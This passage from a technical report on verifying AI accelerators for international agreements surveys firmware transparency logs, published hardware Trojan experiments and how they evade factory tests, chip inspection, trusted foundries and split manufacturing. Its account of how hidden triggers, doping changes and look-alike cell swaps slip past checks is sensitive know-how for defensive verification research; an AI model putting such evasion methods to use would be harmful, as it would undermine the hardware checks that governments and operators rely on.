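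With both, the special version would have to appear in the public log, where monitors could ask for its source and rebuild it. The log would not stop the vendor from signing such a version, whether by choice or under a court order, but it would make the version much harder to keep secret. This works only if somebody rejects firmware that isn't in the log, because a vendor with something to hide would otherwise leave the special version out.

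With Caliptra, the operator could do this itself for any firmware that needs the owner's signature. The operator would sign an update only after finding it in the log, checking the witnesses' signatures and receiving a matching rebuild from a laboratory it trusted.

Designers could also build the check into the chip, so that it would reject firmware without proof of logging. For a log with a million entries, the proof is 640 bytes, about a quarter of the size of one of Caliptra's newer public keys, though the witnesses' signatures would add somewhat more. The chip would also need the witnesses' public keys in its boot code or fuses, and if too many of those witnesses later shut down, it could never accept another update.

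## Laboratory experiments: hiding and finding changes in silicon

The operator in Kuala Lumpur can use a reproducible build and a transparency log to determine which firmware its accelerators should be running, but a chip with altered circuits could falsely attest that it is running that firmware. Engineers call such an alteration, made during design or manufacture, a hardware Trojan. Researchers have built Trojans to see how small they can be, and have tested how many planted changes an inspector can find under a microscope.

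### A hidden login in a processor

In *Designing and implementing malicious hardware* (2008), King, Tucek and colleagues set out to make a processor that would support many kinds of attack. Earlier Trojans had each done a single job, such as leaking the key from an encryption circuit. The researchers changed the source code of Leon3, an open-source processor, loaded the result onto a reprogrammable chip and ran Linux on it.

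The researchers made two modifications to the processor. In the first, the processor monitors its own data for a secret sequence of bytes and, once the sequence appears, stops keeping ordinary programs out of the operating system's memory. The second adds a hidden mode whose instructions are invisible to all other software. An attacker uses this mode by sending the computer an unsolicited network packet. The operating system has to read the packet before discarding it, and by then the processor has loaded the packet's contents as hidden firmware. The firmware then lets anyone who types the password "letmein" log in to any account.

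The original processor had 1,787,958 logic gates. The first modification added 959 and the second 1,341, each an increase of less than 0.1 percent. Stealing a file through the hidden login slowed the computer's other work by 1.34 percent, compared with 1.32 percent when the attacker stole the same file with the real password. Leaving the hidden login on permanently slowed other work by 13 percent, which made it more conspicuous.

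King and colleagues argue that factory tests would probably miss such a Trojan. A tester feeds inputs to a chip and checks the outputs, but can try only a tiny share of the possibilities. Even a modest processor with 16 registers and 80 kilobytes of fast memory has at least 2^655,872 possible states, and the Trojan does nothing until one particular sequence arrives. Their argument rests on a calculation rather than a test result, but it is hard to dispute.

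Published source code would have helped here. The two modifications added 68 and 117 lines to a design of about 11,000, so a careful reviewer of the RTL would have had a fair chance of noticing them. Later experiments concern attackers who change the chip after the source has been reviewed.

### A Trojan with no extra parts

Becker (2013) presented a Trojan that adds no logic gates or wires. The attacker changes only the doping of a few existing transistors, so that some circuits always output a 0 or always output a 1. All the wiring layers and the layer that forms the transistors' gates still look correct.

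Becker and his colleagues tried this on a design derived from the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. The generator holds two secret 128-bit values, which it refreshes with physical noise and scrambles with a standard cipher to produce its output. The Trojan fixes one value completely and all but 32 bits of the other. The output still looks random because the cipher scrambles it, but it now depends on only 32 random bits, which have 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible values. An attacker who knows the fixed parts and tries a million possibilities a second would get through all of them in

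4,294,967,296 ÷ 1,000,000 = 4,295 seconds

or about 72 minutes. With 128 random bits, the search would be hopeless.

The weakened generator passed NIST's statistical tests for random numbers. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Stealthy Hardware Trojan that Can Affect Intel Ivy Bridge Processors* quotes the researchers as saying that it also passed the chip's built-in self-test. This test feeds the generator a fixed input, reduces its 512-bit output to a short checksum, and compares that with a stored checksum. Becker shows that the Trojan's output is wrong but still has the right checksum. Many outputs share the same checksum, so an attacker can search for fixed values that give the expected one. Blaze had exploited a short checksum in much the same way to defeat Clipper's escrow.

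For security reasons, the generator's only functional test was its self-test, presumably because a tester who could read its internal values could also steal them. A root of trust that generates its own identity key faces the same problem.

A doping change can only disable existing circuits or fix their outputs at a constant value, which makes it difficult for an attacker to add a trigger that keeps the Trojan dormant. The altered circuit therefore misbehaves all the time, and a test that happens to exercise it in the right way will expose it.

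### One gate and a capacitor

Yang, Hicks and colleagues (2016), in *A2*, designed a tiny, dormant Trojan and had it manufactured. Its trigger contains a capacitor, a component that stores electric charge. A little charge flows into the capacitor each time a nearby wire in the processor switches, then slowly leaks away. Ordinary programs rarely switch this wire, so the capacitor stays almost empty. A program written to activate the Trojan can switch the wire rapidly, and after about 7 to 14 switches the capacitor holds enough charge to change one stored bit, which records whether the current program has full control of the processor. The trigger resets itself a few microseconds after the switching stops.

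The researchers assumed that the attacker worked at the foundry and had only the finished layout. This attacker cannot enlarge the chip or move anything on it, and does not know what tests the chip will face. But layouts normally contain some empty space where the trigger can fit. It measures only 6.4 by 2 micrometres, on a chip of 2.1 square millimetres containing an open-source processor called OR1200. A version of the trigger built from ordinary digital logic took 91 cells, while the capacitor version needed as few as one.

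The attack worked on all ten chips tested, at six temperatures from −25°C to 100°C. Five ordinary programs, chosen to exercise different parts of the processor, never set it off. The trigger would also be extremely hard to detect electrically:

- **Power:** Simulations put its consumption at no more than half a microwatt. Repeated readings of the whole processor's consumption varied by up to 3 microwatts either way.
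- **Delay:** It slows the wire it draws on by 1.2 picoseconds, in a clock cycle of about 4,000 picoseconds.

Some detection methods compare a suspect chip's power use with that of a "golden chip", one known to be clean. The first such method, according to its inventors, could detect only Trojans that made up at least 0.01 percent of the circuit. Yang and colleagues say their Trojan is about a tenth of that size. They did not test their chips against every published defence, so their claim to evade most of them rests partly on reasoning from these measurements.

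An accelerator with a Trojan like this in its root of trust could pass every acceptance test in Kuala Lumpur and still be controlled by anyone who knew how to trigger the Trojan. They would first have to run a program on the right processor, which would be easy on a computer that runs customers' software but much harder on a root of trust that accepts only signed code.

### Inspectors reply

In 2014, a year after Becker's presentation, Sugawara and colleagues showed that doping changes can be seen. If an inspector strips a chip past its wiring to the contacts on the transistors, areas with different doping can look different under an electron microscope. Yang and colleagues cite an estimate that this costs 16 times as much as stopping at the metal wiring. Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting good enough images of a whole chip would be expensive and difficult. A laboratory could therefore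 check a suspicious circuit for altered doping, but would struggle to check every transistor.

The best public test of microscope inspection took place in Bochum, Germany. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* describes how a team led by Endres Puschner and Steffen Becker (not the Becker of the doping experiment) examined chips from four manufacturing generations, labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm). Smaller numbers mean newer, denser chips.

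The team could not add Trojans to finished chips, so they altered the layouts instead. Their colleague Thorben Moos, who had designed the chips and still had the layouts, made 40 small changes to the layouts so that the untouched chips no longer matched them. The others did not know what he had changed or where. They ground and etched the chips, took several thousand images of the lowest layers and had software compare every standard cell with the altered layout.

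They found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28 nm chip. In an interview with the trade fair COMPAMED, Steffen Becker said the team had found every newly added cell on all four chips. The missed changes were cells that Moos had replaced with others of the same size.

This result suggests that inspection could expose an attack like A2. Yang and colleagues doubted that a microscope would reveal their Trojan, because one malicious gate looks much like all the others. But an inspector who has the layout only needs to notice a gate that isn't in it.

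The team thought better images would help with the replaced cells. They had not worked in a clean room, and on the 28 nm chip a single hair or speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells. A better microscope would cost millions of dollars, according to Becker.

### Cells that look the same

Dorschel and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the Bochum study, returned to its images in March 2026 to test whether the microscope was to blame. In images taken from the back of a chip, the most reliable features are bright dots, the ends of vertical metal connections called vias. The researchers aligned images of 50 copies of each type of cell and kept only the dots that appeared in most of them. This removed most of the noise and left a clean pattern for each type.

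They then compared the patterns of every pair of cells with the same width but different functions. Each pair's score is the share of dots that match, so identical patterns score 1. In one of their examples, two cells have 16 dots between them, of which 12 line up, so the score is 0.75.

The average score was between 0.35 and 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 on the 28 nm chip. Five pairs on the 28 nm chip scored 1, compared with one each on the 90 nm and 40 nm chips and none on the 65 nm chip. In most of the closest pairs, one cell gives exactly the opposite output of the other. For example, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0, while a buffer passes it on as a 1, and several inverters on the 28 nm chip have a matching buffer. The researchers call such pairs invisible inversions. If two cells have dots in the same places, sharper images of the same layers would not tell them apart.

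The new patterns also improved detection. This table gives the results for the replaced cells in the original experiment, six on each chip:

| Generation | Found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | more than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

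The 65 nm images contained bright blemishes that the software misidentified as vias. The older method handled these well, so Dorschel and colleagues recommend using the two together.

The perfect score in 2026 is less reassuring than it looks, because Moos had chosen his replacements more or less at random, while a real attacker would choose cells that look alike. When the researchers tested the new method on the five identical pairs from the 28 nm chip, it missed most of the swaps.

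To show what an attacker could do with such pairs, they designed two Trojans for Ibex, the open-source processor core that OpenTitan uses. They swapped three cells in a 65 nm layout and two in a 28 nm layout, without moving any wires. Either change makes the processor treat every program as fully privileged, so a program could bypass secure boot or read the chip's keys. They tested the designs in simulation but did not manufacture them, because the Bochum images already showed what nearly all the cells would look like.

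These Trojans have no trigger, so a simple test of whether an unprivileged program can read memory it should not would reveal them. A dormant version would need many more swaps, which would give an inspector more chances to find one. Dorschel and colleagues also considered only swaps within the foundry's normal catalogue of cells, leaving out attackers who change the doping or redraw the inside of a cell.

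To avoid the identical pairs, the researchers told the design software not to use the nine types of cell involved at 28 nm. This made the chip only 0.013 percent larger, increased its power use by 0.022 percent and worsened its timing by 0.047 percent. An attacker could still put one of the banned cells into the layout, but no permitted cell would look like it. A government negotiating over governance firmware could reasonably ask for this precaution in the root of trust.

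Leading accelerators are made with much newer processes than 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to become even harder to tell apart as chips shrink, but their evidence includes only one 28 nm design and nothing newer.

### Inspection that leaves the chip working

All these microscope methods destroy the chip. The operator in Kuala Lumpur would much rather inspect an accelerator and then use it.

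X-rays pass through a whole chip and can produce a three-dimensional image of its wiring. In the sharpest version, ptychography, a narrow beam scans the chip in overlapping spots, and a computer reconstructs the image from how the X-rays scatter. Holler and colleagues published high-resolution X-ray images of integrated circuits in 2017 and 2019. Dorschel and colleagues note that such methods have so far required a synchrotron, a particle accelerator the size of a large building. A government might send a few disputed chips to a synchrotron, but an ordinary customer could not check a delivery that way.

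Infrared inspection, by contrast, is very cheap. Silicon is opaque to visible light but transparent to infrared, and an ordinary digital camera can detect some infrared after a slight modification. Andrew Huang's *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) describes how an inspector can shine infrared light with a wavelength of about 1,050 nm through the back of a chip and photograph the reflections from its lowest metal layers. The chip can stay on its circuit board inside a finished product.

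The method suits packages that leave the back of the silicon accessible, which are increasingly common for small chips. An accelerator sits under a large cooler, so its owner would at least have to take the server apart to use the method. A small standalone root of trust in such a package would be a better candidate.

The main limitation is the wavelength of the light. An ordinary microscope cannot separate details much closer together than half that wavelength, or about 525 nm here, and many features of a modern chip would fit into that distance. Huang claims only that the method constrains a chip's large and medium-sized features. It might reveal an extra or missing memory block, or show that somebody has substituted a different chip.

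The sizes of the Trojans in the earlier experiments roughly indicate what this would catch. The 91-cell digital trigger that Yang and colleagues built for comparison occupied 382 square micrometres, or about 4.2 per cell. At that density, the 1,341 gates of King's hidden mode would fill a square about 75 micrometres across. An infrared camera could probably reveal a new circuit of that size in a previously empty area, but not if the attacker had scattered its gates among thousands of others. A capacitor trigger 2 micrometres wide would appear as a blur at best, and a buffer swapped for an inverter would not show up.

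### From two square millimetres to eight hundred

Help Net Security's *How to combat hardware Trojans by detecting microchip manipulations* gives the inspected area of one of the Bochum chips as about two square millimetres. A leading AI accelerator such as Nvidia's H100 has a main chip of roughly 800 square millimetres:

800 ÷ 2 = 400

Even if the circuits were no denser than those in Bochum, an inspector would have to prepare and photograph 400 times the area and keep dust off all of it.

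Computing time would be a smaller problem. Dorschel and colleagues needed about 20 hours on a laptop to find the vias in their 28 nm images. If that chip also had an inspected area of two square millimetres, the same work for the accelerator would take

400 × 20 hours = 8,000 hours

or 11 months. An inspector could divide the images among 400 computers and finish in a day. But a newer chip has many more cells in each square millimetre, so the images would need finer detail and there would be far more of them.

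False alarms also increase with the number of cells on a chip. The Bochum team had about 500 among more than 1.5 million cells, or roughly one in 3,000, and could sort them out by hand. At the same rate, an accelerator with a billion cells would produce about 330,000. Checking them at one minute each would take 5,500 hours, or nearly three years for one full-time inspector.

These images show only the lowest layers. Someone could reroute a wire higher up without moving any cells, so the inspector would also have to strip and photograph the upper layers.

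Inspecting only the root of trust is more realistic. The complete Caliptra subsystem has about 1.64 million gates, close to the number of cells the Bochum team checked across its four chips, although designers count gates and cells slightly differently. Yang and colleagues similarly suggest concentrating on the area around the circuits that matter most for security. Inspecting Caliptra would still mean working at the accelerator's process generation, because Caliptra is part of the same piece of silicon.

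The inspection would also have to include any outside circuits the root of trust relies on, such as those that make the first firmware measurement in Caliptra's passive mode.

### How many chips to destroy

If inspection destroys the chip, the operator can check only a sample. Suppose that a fraction *f* of the chips is altered and that inspection always reveals an alteration. One chip chosen at random is clean with probability 1 − *f*. In a large delivery, *n* randomly chosen chips are all clean with probability (1 − *f*)^*n*, so the chance of catching at least one altered chip is

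1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

To make this 95 percent, the operator needs an *n* for which (1 − *f*)^*n* is no more than 0.05. Taking logarithms gives

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *f*)

The operator has to destroy 299 chips if 1 percent of the chips are altered, and 2,995 if 0.1 percent are.

King and colleagues, citing a source from 2000, wrote that reverse-engineering one chip could cost up to $250,000 and take a week. A modern accelerator is far more complicated, but even at that price, reverse-engineering 299 chips would cost almost $75 million, and a laboratory that examined one a week would need nearly six years.

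Inspections also miss some altered chips. If a laboratory detects only half of them, as the Bochum team did with the replaced cells at 28 nm, the fraction of chips it would detect as altered falls from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, and the required sample rises to 598 chips. A larger sample does not help if the swap is invisible under the microscope.

Under the formula, the operator needs to inspect far fewer chips if the attacker altered the masks. Every chip made from an altered mask has the same change, so *f* is 1 for that batch and thoroughly inspecting one chip could be enough. To alter only some of the chips, an attacker would have to make a second set of masks or swap chips after they left the factory.

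The worst case for the operator is one altered chip meant for one customer. Suppose that the data centre in Kuala Lumpur receives 5,000 accelerators and a foreign intelligence service has tampered with one of them. If the operator destroys 299 at random, the chance that the altered chip is among them is

299 ÷ 5,000 = 6 percent

To have a 95 percent chance of finding the altered chip, the operator would have to destroy 4,750 of its 5,000 accelerators.

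Sampling therefore helps one side of an agreement more than the other. It could give a government useful evidence against large-scale cheating, because a state that wants to evade a limit on large training runs needs many chips that give false reports. If the state had altered 1,000 of the 5,000 chips, so that *f* is 20 percent, inspectors would need only 14 samples to have a 95 percent chance of catching it. Sampling would do little for a buyer who fears being singled out, because a spy may need only one altered chip in the right place.

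These figures hold only if the inspectors choose the chips themselves, after delivery. A vendor that picked the samples could leave out the altered chips. The result also applies only to the delivery the sample came from.

### What an open layout adds

The Bochum inspection was possible because Moos had designed the chips and could supply their layouts. The buyer of an accelerator with an open root of trust lacks this access, because the final layouts of Caliptra and OpenTitan chips are closed. An inspector could run the published RTL through design software to produce a layout, but it would differ from the vendor's in thousands of harmless ways.

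Without a layout, an inspector can compare several chips. This could expose one that differs from the rest, but it would not reveal a change that they all share, such as one made in the mask. A published layout would let any laboratory look for such changes, and laboratories in rival countries could check each other's results. A vendor could instead show the layout to selected inspectors under a confidentiality agreement, but everyone else would then have to trust those inspectors.

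Yang and colleagues note that openness also helps attackers, because a public specification makes it easier for someone at the foundry to work out which wires to tamper with. The advantage is probably small, because the foundry has the layout anyway, and chip designers routinely use software that converts it back into a list of gates. Yang and colleagues found the bit they wanted in a list without meaningful names by running programs that changed that bit at known moments. Keeping the layout secret would slow such an attacker down a little, but the buyer would have nothing to compare the chip against.

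Even with a fully published layout, some changes would be hard to detect. Foundries adjust layouts during production, doping changes need the more expensive kind of microscopy, and some swapped cells look identical. As of late 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparison of an entire leading accelerator with its layout, even one that destroyed the chip. No published method can check every transistor in an accelerator and leave it usable.

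Some researchers therefore suggest checking how a chip behaves while it runs. Yang and colleagues propose using trusted circuits to monitor untrusted ones for actions that the specification forbids. In an accelerator, a small monitor might raise an alarm if a program gained full privileges without following the proper steps. But somebody has to manufacture the monitor too, and a foundry that would tamper with the accelerator might tamper with both.

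Several chips could also do the same work and compare their answers. King and colleagues cite a proof that tolerating *m* malicious chips can take 3*m* + 1 chips, so protection against a single one takes four. This would be far too expensive for whole accelerators, though perhaps not for a small root of trust. The four should also come from different factories, because the method works only if no attacker can reach more than one of them. King and colleagues counted only 59 foundries that could process the most advanced wafers of the time.

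## Government programmes and tests: trusted foundries and split manufacturing

No laboratory can yet check every transistor in an accelerator and leave the chip working, so a buyer also has to consider who made it. The US Defense Department has worried about this for more than 20 years and has had sensitive chips made in factories with vetted staff. American agencies have also funded research into split manufacturing, in which an untrusted foundry makes the transistors and a trusted one adds wiring that the first never sees.

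### Vetted people in vetted factories

The Defense Department and the NSA began the Trusted Foundry Program in 2004. Mak (2015) recounts its history in *Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, testimony for the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Advanced factories cost billions of dollars, most production had moved to Asia, and the department bought too few chips to influence the market. So an NSA office managed a contract with IBM, the only American company that could make the leading-edge chips (defined by GAO as 90 nm or below) that the government needed.

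From 2006, other companies could join by obtaining accreditation, which requires security clearances for both buildings and staff. Accreditation also requires records of who has held each item, internal and external audits, and controls on the manufacturing process, according to slides from an industry conference (NDIA, 2024). The Potomac Institute, an American research organisation, calls the programme's name a misnomer because it also covers design, packaging and testing.

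Accreditation thus depends on the integrity of people and procedures. It reduces the chance that an employee will swap one cell for another in a layout and makes it easier to trace anyone who does, but it does not show that a particular chip is free of tampering.

By August 2014 the department had 64 trusted suppliers, and 16 of them, including IBM, could fabricate chips. Industry officials told GAO that contractors made little use of any except IBM, because the others lacked IBM's newest processes. IBM then announced that it would transfer its chip factories to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company owned by Abu Dhabi, and completed the transfer in July 2015. Mak told Congress that the department had no near-term alternative, although an advisory board had urged it ten years earlier to plan for such problems.

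### Falling behind, and the turn to Intel

The trusted factories have lagged behind commercial ones ever since. Merritt (2017) reported in *U.S. Paves Roads to Trusted Fabs* that the government was working with a single factory that could make nothing finer than 32 nm. GlobalFoundries later stopped developing its 7 nm process. A white paper quoted by Semiconductor Engineering had already warned that the lack of accredited advanced foundries could "precipitate a crisis" for the department.

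In 2023 the US government accredited GlobalFoundries' factory in Malta, New York, at the highest level for its 12 nm process, according to Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023). The Defense Microelectronics Activity, which runs the accreditation programme, also gave the company a ten-year contract worth up to $3.13 billion (DMEA). Leading AI accelerators use processes several generations newer than 12 nm.

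The department has also looked for ways to use factories it does not control. Merritt describes a plan to develop technologies by 2019 that would make any foundry a trusted source for classified chips. This approach, often called quantifiable assurance, relies on measured evidence about the chip at each stage rather than on security clearances. It would suit foreign buyers much better, because they could check the evidence themselves but cannot check an American clearance. But the evidence has to come from tests and inspections like those in Bochum, which do not yet cover a whole leading-edge chip.

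The government has also funded a more advanced domestic source. Intel (2024) announced an award of up to $3 billion for Secure Enclave, a programme to expand trusted manufacturing of leading-edge chips. Tom's Hardware reports that the Pentagon had been due to contribute $2.5 billion but withdrew, and that a separate cleanroom for military chips would be almost impossible to afford. Intel therefore seems to have found another way to meet the security requirements. The business may also be unattractive to manufacturers. Fortune (2024) cites a National Academies report which found that companies in the older programme often struggled to meet the Pentagon's requirements or earn a return.

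In July 2026 Intel (2026) said it had completed RAMP-C, an earlier defence programme that paid Nvidia and others to run test chips on Intel's 18A process. Nvidia bought shares in Intel in a deal that closed in December 2025, but Tom's Hardware notes that their agreement does not commit Nvidia to using Intel to make any chips. Outside customers accounted for only $293 million of the $5.8 billion that Intel's foundry division earned in the second quarter of 2026. The United States has an accredited source at 12 nm and is paying for one at the leading edge, but neither makes the leading AI accelerators.

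### Splitting one chip between two factories

Split manufacturing is meant to give chip designers the benefits of an advanced foundry without having to trust it. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford proposed it to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in about 2006, according to *A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020). IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, took it up in its Trusted Integrated Chips programme.

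The method uses the order in which factories build a chip, starting with the transistors and adding layers of wiring on top:

1. The designer completes the layout and chooses a wiring layer at which to divide it.
2. The advanced foundry receives only the lower part of the layout, and makes the transistors and the wires up to that layer.
3. The trusted foundry receives the unfinished wafers, lines up its own equipment with the existing wires, and adds the remaining layers.

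The advanced foundry sees millions of gates but not all the connections between them, so it should have more trouble copying the chip or working out which gate is worth tampering with. Perez and Pagliarini report that test chips had almost no manufacturing faults and lost about 5 percent in performance.

The two factories' processes must fit together. Where they meet, the trusted foundry's vertical connection has to land on the other foundry's wire with a small margin on each side. If the connection is 70 nm wide and needs a margin of 10 nm, the wire must be at least

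70 + (2 × 10) = 90 nm

wide. The lowest wires in a leading process are far narrower. An older trusted factory would have to take over higher up, where the wires are thicker, but by then the first foundry has seen more of the circuit. A low split causes other problems. Memory blocks typically use four or five wiring layers, so designers would have to redesign any that the split cuts through. Perez and Pagliarini add that it is hard to find two compatible foundries willing to work together, and that the method was not part of the normal supply chain in 2020.

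### Guessing the hidden wires

The wiring may not stay hidden. Design software puts connected gates close together, because short wires are faster and use less power, so a gate's position is a clue to its connections. In 2013, Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri used this clue in *Is Split Manufacturing Secure?*, in what became known as a proximity attack. For each unconnected input, their program listed the outputs that could sensibly feed it, excluding, for example, any that would create a loop, and chose the nearest.

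Across a standard set of small test circuits, ranging from six to about 3,500 gates, the attack recovered 96 percent of the missing connections on average. But it relied on designers having divided the circuits into blocks with few connections between them, and many modern designs are not divided this way. When Wang and colleagues tried the same attack in 2018 on an undivided version of a circuit called c7552, its success rate fell from 94 to 42 percent.

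Others improved the attack. Wang and colleagues also considered timing, the direction in which the cut wires pointed and how many inputs each gate could drive. Magaña and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, attacked a much larger circuit. Li, Knechtel and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective*, trained a neural network on layouts whose connections they knew, then gave it pictures and measurements of layouts it had not seen. Perez and Pagliarini supply the other results in this table:

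| Attack | Circuit and number of gates | Wiring layers visible | Connections recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rajendran and colleagues, 2013 | c7552, 3,513 | Not stated | 94% |
| Magaña and colleagues, 2016 | superblue1, 847,000 | 2 | 5.5% at best |
| Wang and colleagues, 2018 | b18, 94,249 | Not stated | 17% |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2018 | superblue1, 847,000 | 4 | 2.6% |
| Li and colleagues | b18, 94,249 | 1 | 4.6% |
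| Li and colleagues | b18, 94,249 | 3 | 24% |

Li and colleagues recovered an average of 11 percent of connections with one wiring layer visible and 66 percent with three. The 66 percent average excludes the two largest circuits, on which the older attack used for comparison ran out of time. Their method recovered only 19 and 24 percent of the connections in those two.

Large circuits are therefore much harder to reconstruct, which is encouraging for accelerator-sized chips. But an attacker can insert a hardware Trojan without reconstructing the whole circuit. Yang and colleagues needed to find only one suitable wire and one stored bit for their capacitor attack. Magaña and colleagues usually guessed the wrong connection, but their list of candidates contained the right one 82 percent of the time.

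Chen and colleagues instead treated the missing wiring as a logic puzzle and ignored distance. Perez and Pagliarini report that this approach recovered a circuit equivalent to the whole of b18. Li and colleagues note that an attack of this kind used a working copy of the chip to test guesses about the wiring. A foundry making the first batch would not have a working copy, but could buy one once the chip was on sale.

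### What happens if the design is public

All these experiments measure how well a foundry can reconstruct a design it has not seen, but anyone can download the RTL of Caliptra or OpenTitan. Perez and Pagliarini conclude that giving the foundry the complete gate list "completely nullifies" the protection. Ordinary split manufacturing breaks Kerckhoffs's rule because it relies on the attacker not having the design.

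Their conclusion may be slightly too strong. Two companies can run the same published RTL through design software and get different lists of gates. Even with the right list, the foundry has to match each entry to one of thousands of similar gates on the wafer. But the foundry knows the cell library and can buy the same software, and any wires it can see will help with the matching. A government that wanted both open source code and protection from the foundry could not safely count on the gates being hard to list and match.

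*A New Paradigm in Split Manufacturing* (2019) tries to follow Kerckhoffs's principle by keeping a key secret instead of the design. The designers add gates that make the circuit work properly only when certain inputs have the right values, and the trusted foundry sets those values in its wiring. The paper proves the scheme secure against an untrusted foundry that has only the lower part of the layout. If the untrusted foundry also had the published design, it could probably work out which key makes the locked circuit behave as published.

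### Hiding a gate in a crowd

*Securing Computer Hardware Using 3D Integrated Circuit (IC) Technology and Split Manufacturing* (Imeson, Emtenan and colleagues, 2013) assumes that the foundry already knows the complete gate list, and so what the circuit does. The designer tries to hide only which physical gate does which job, by moving some wires to a separate layer made by a trusted factory. The circuit is *k*-secure when every gate on the list could be any of at least *k* gates on the wafer.

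Suppose a published circuit has four identical gates. Gate 1 feeds gate 2, and gate 3 feeds gate 4. Gate 2 gives the final approval to new firmware, so a dishonest foundry wants to find it. The designer has hidden all the wires to the rest of the chip and must decide whether to hide either of the two wires inside the circuit.

- **Both wires visible:** The foundry sees two identical pairs. Gate 2 is at the receiving end of one of them, so it has two candidates.
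- **One wire hidden:** The foundry sees one pair and two single gates. If the pair is gates 1 and 2, the target is at its receiving end. If the pair is gates 3 and 4, the target is one of the single gates. That makes three candidates.
- **Both wires hidden:** Any of the four gates could be gate 2.

The other gates have the same number of candidates in each case, so *k* is 2, 3 or 4. When *k* is 4, a foundry that tampers with one candidate at random has a 25 percent chance of hitting the right one. It could tamper with all four, but that takes more changes and is easier to notice.

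Security of this kind makes a chip slower and larger and increases its power use. Each hidden wire has to go up to the trusted layer and back, which makes it longer. If the circuit contained a single gate of an unusual type, the foundry would recognise it however many wires were hidden, so the designer would have to rebuild its function from common types. To reduce the foundry's chance of guessing a gate correctly to 1 percent, every gate would need 100 candidates. Imeson and colleagues measured the trade-off between security and these drawbacks on standard test circuits, which are far smaller than an accelerator.

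The scheme works well with published RTL, but not with a published layout. A laboratory that photographs a chip needs the layout for comparison, but the layout also shows which gate is which. A vendor could keep it secret until the foundry had finished the last wafer and then publish it for inspectors. That would work for one batch, but before ordering another, the vendor would have to rearrange the gates and pay for new masks, because the foundry could identify the gates from the published layout. The foundry could also identify them by taking apart a finished chip from the first batch.

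### Whose trust a trusted foundry earns

As of late 2026, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the leading accelerators designed by Nvidia, AMD and Google, mostly in Taiwan. It also does much of the packaging, which joins the processor to stacks of memory from South Korean and American suppliers. TSMC began making Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in 2025, but at first they had to go to Taiwan for packaging.

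Moving all this work to accredited American factories would give the US government better grounds for believing that Chinese agents had not altered the chips, but it would give the operator in Kuala Lumpur no more reason to believe that the American government hadn't. Accreditation means that the US government has vetted the factory's staff, who may have a legal duty to keep its secrets. The US government also took a stake of about 10 percent in Intel in August 2025. For a buyer who fears an American backdoor, a factory with close ties to Washington may be worse than an ordinary commercial one.

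China would face the same problem if it vetted the staff of a Chinese foundry, because American officials would not accept its word that the chips reported accurately. The trusted foundry programme was designed for a customer that owns the secrets, employs the inspectors and uses the chips itself. Under an agreement between rivals, different governments hold these roles.

Split manufacturing still requires a trusted party, because the factory that makes the upper wiring receives the whole design and could reroute a wire. Using an American factory for this step would protect the American government from TSMC, but the buyer would be no better protected than before.

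### A checker on an older process

A more promising approach is to leave the accelerator untrusted and have a simpler chip control its communications. Designers now often build large processors from smaller chips, called chiplets, mounted on a slab of silicon called an interposer. An ordinary interposer contains only the wires that connect the chiplets. *2.5D Root of Trust* (Williams, Nabeel and colleagues, 2026) proposes an active interposer, which also contains logic to control communication between the chiplets.

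When a chiplet sends a request to read or write memory, a monitor in the interposer looks up the address in a table of permissions. It passes the request on if the table allows it, and otherwise blocks it and returns an error. A chiplet cannot send requests under another chiplet's identity, because the circuit that identifies it is in the interposer. Another kind of monitor checks the messages that keep processors' copies of the same data consistent. Without this check, a Trojan could use those messages to overwrite memory it is not permitted to change.

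An active interposer can use a 65 or 90 nm process. Williams and colleagues think a fully trusted domestic factory could realistically make it, and *Hardware Design and Security in the Era of Chiplets and LLMs* (2026) agrees. Old processes also suit an international agreement because many countries, including China, have factories that can use them, and because inspectors can see more under a microscope. The Bochum team found every change on its 65 and 90 nm chips.

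In a design with 64 processor cores, the message checks slowed standard programs by about 4 percent on average. The secured design also needed 18.5 percent less silicon and 3.2 percent less power than an unsecured one with an ordinary interposer, because the active interposer took over other jobs from the chiplets. These figures come from the researchers' own earlier work, and the speed test used general-purpose programs. It is unclear whether circuits on a 65 nm process could check all of an AI accelerator's memory traffic without slowing it down. A checker on the accelerator's outside connections, like the interlock in the flexHEG proposal, would have much less traffic to check.

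A checker limits where a compromised chip can send data, but it cannot verify the chip's calculations. Both sides also have to trust the checker, which again raises the question of who makes it.

### Making the checker twice

Rivals could each make their own checker, as Petrie and Aarne suggested for the flexHEG's guarantee processor. For example, an American factory and a Chinese factory could each make a 65 nm checker from the same published RTL, and every accelerator in Kuala Lumpur could carry both.

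A location report would count only if both checkers had signed it. The American government would trust the American signature and the Chinese government the Chinese one, so neither would have to trust the other's factory. Data leaving the accelerator would pass through the two checkers in turn. A hidden message would have to get past both, whether it came from the accelerator or from one of the checkers.

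Random numbers need more care, because a rigged chip could supply predictable ones. The checkers could each produce a number and combine the two with XOR. The result is unpredictable as long as one of the numbers is unpredictable and the other doesn't depend on it. Both chips would have to exchange hashes of their numbers before revealing them, so that neither could choose its number after seeing the other's.

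Duplicate manufacture avoids split manufacturing's conflict with openness. It does not depend on hiding anything from the factories, so both of them and every inspector can have the RTL and the layout. It also needs public review, because two faithful copies of a flawed design have the same flaw. If the blocs designed their checkers separately, they would be less likely to share a flaw, but harmless differences between the designs could trigger the lock.

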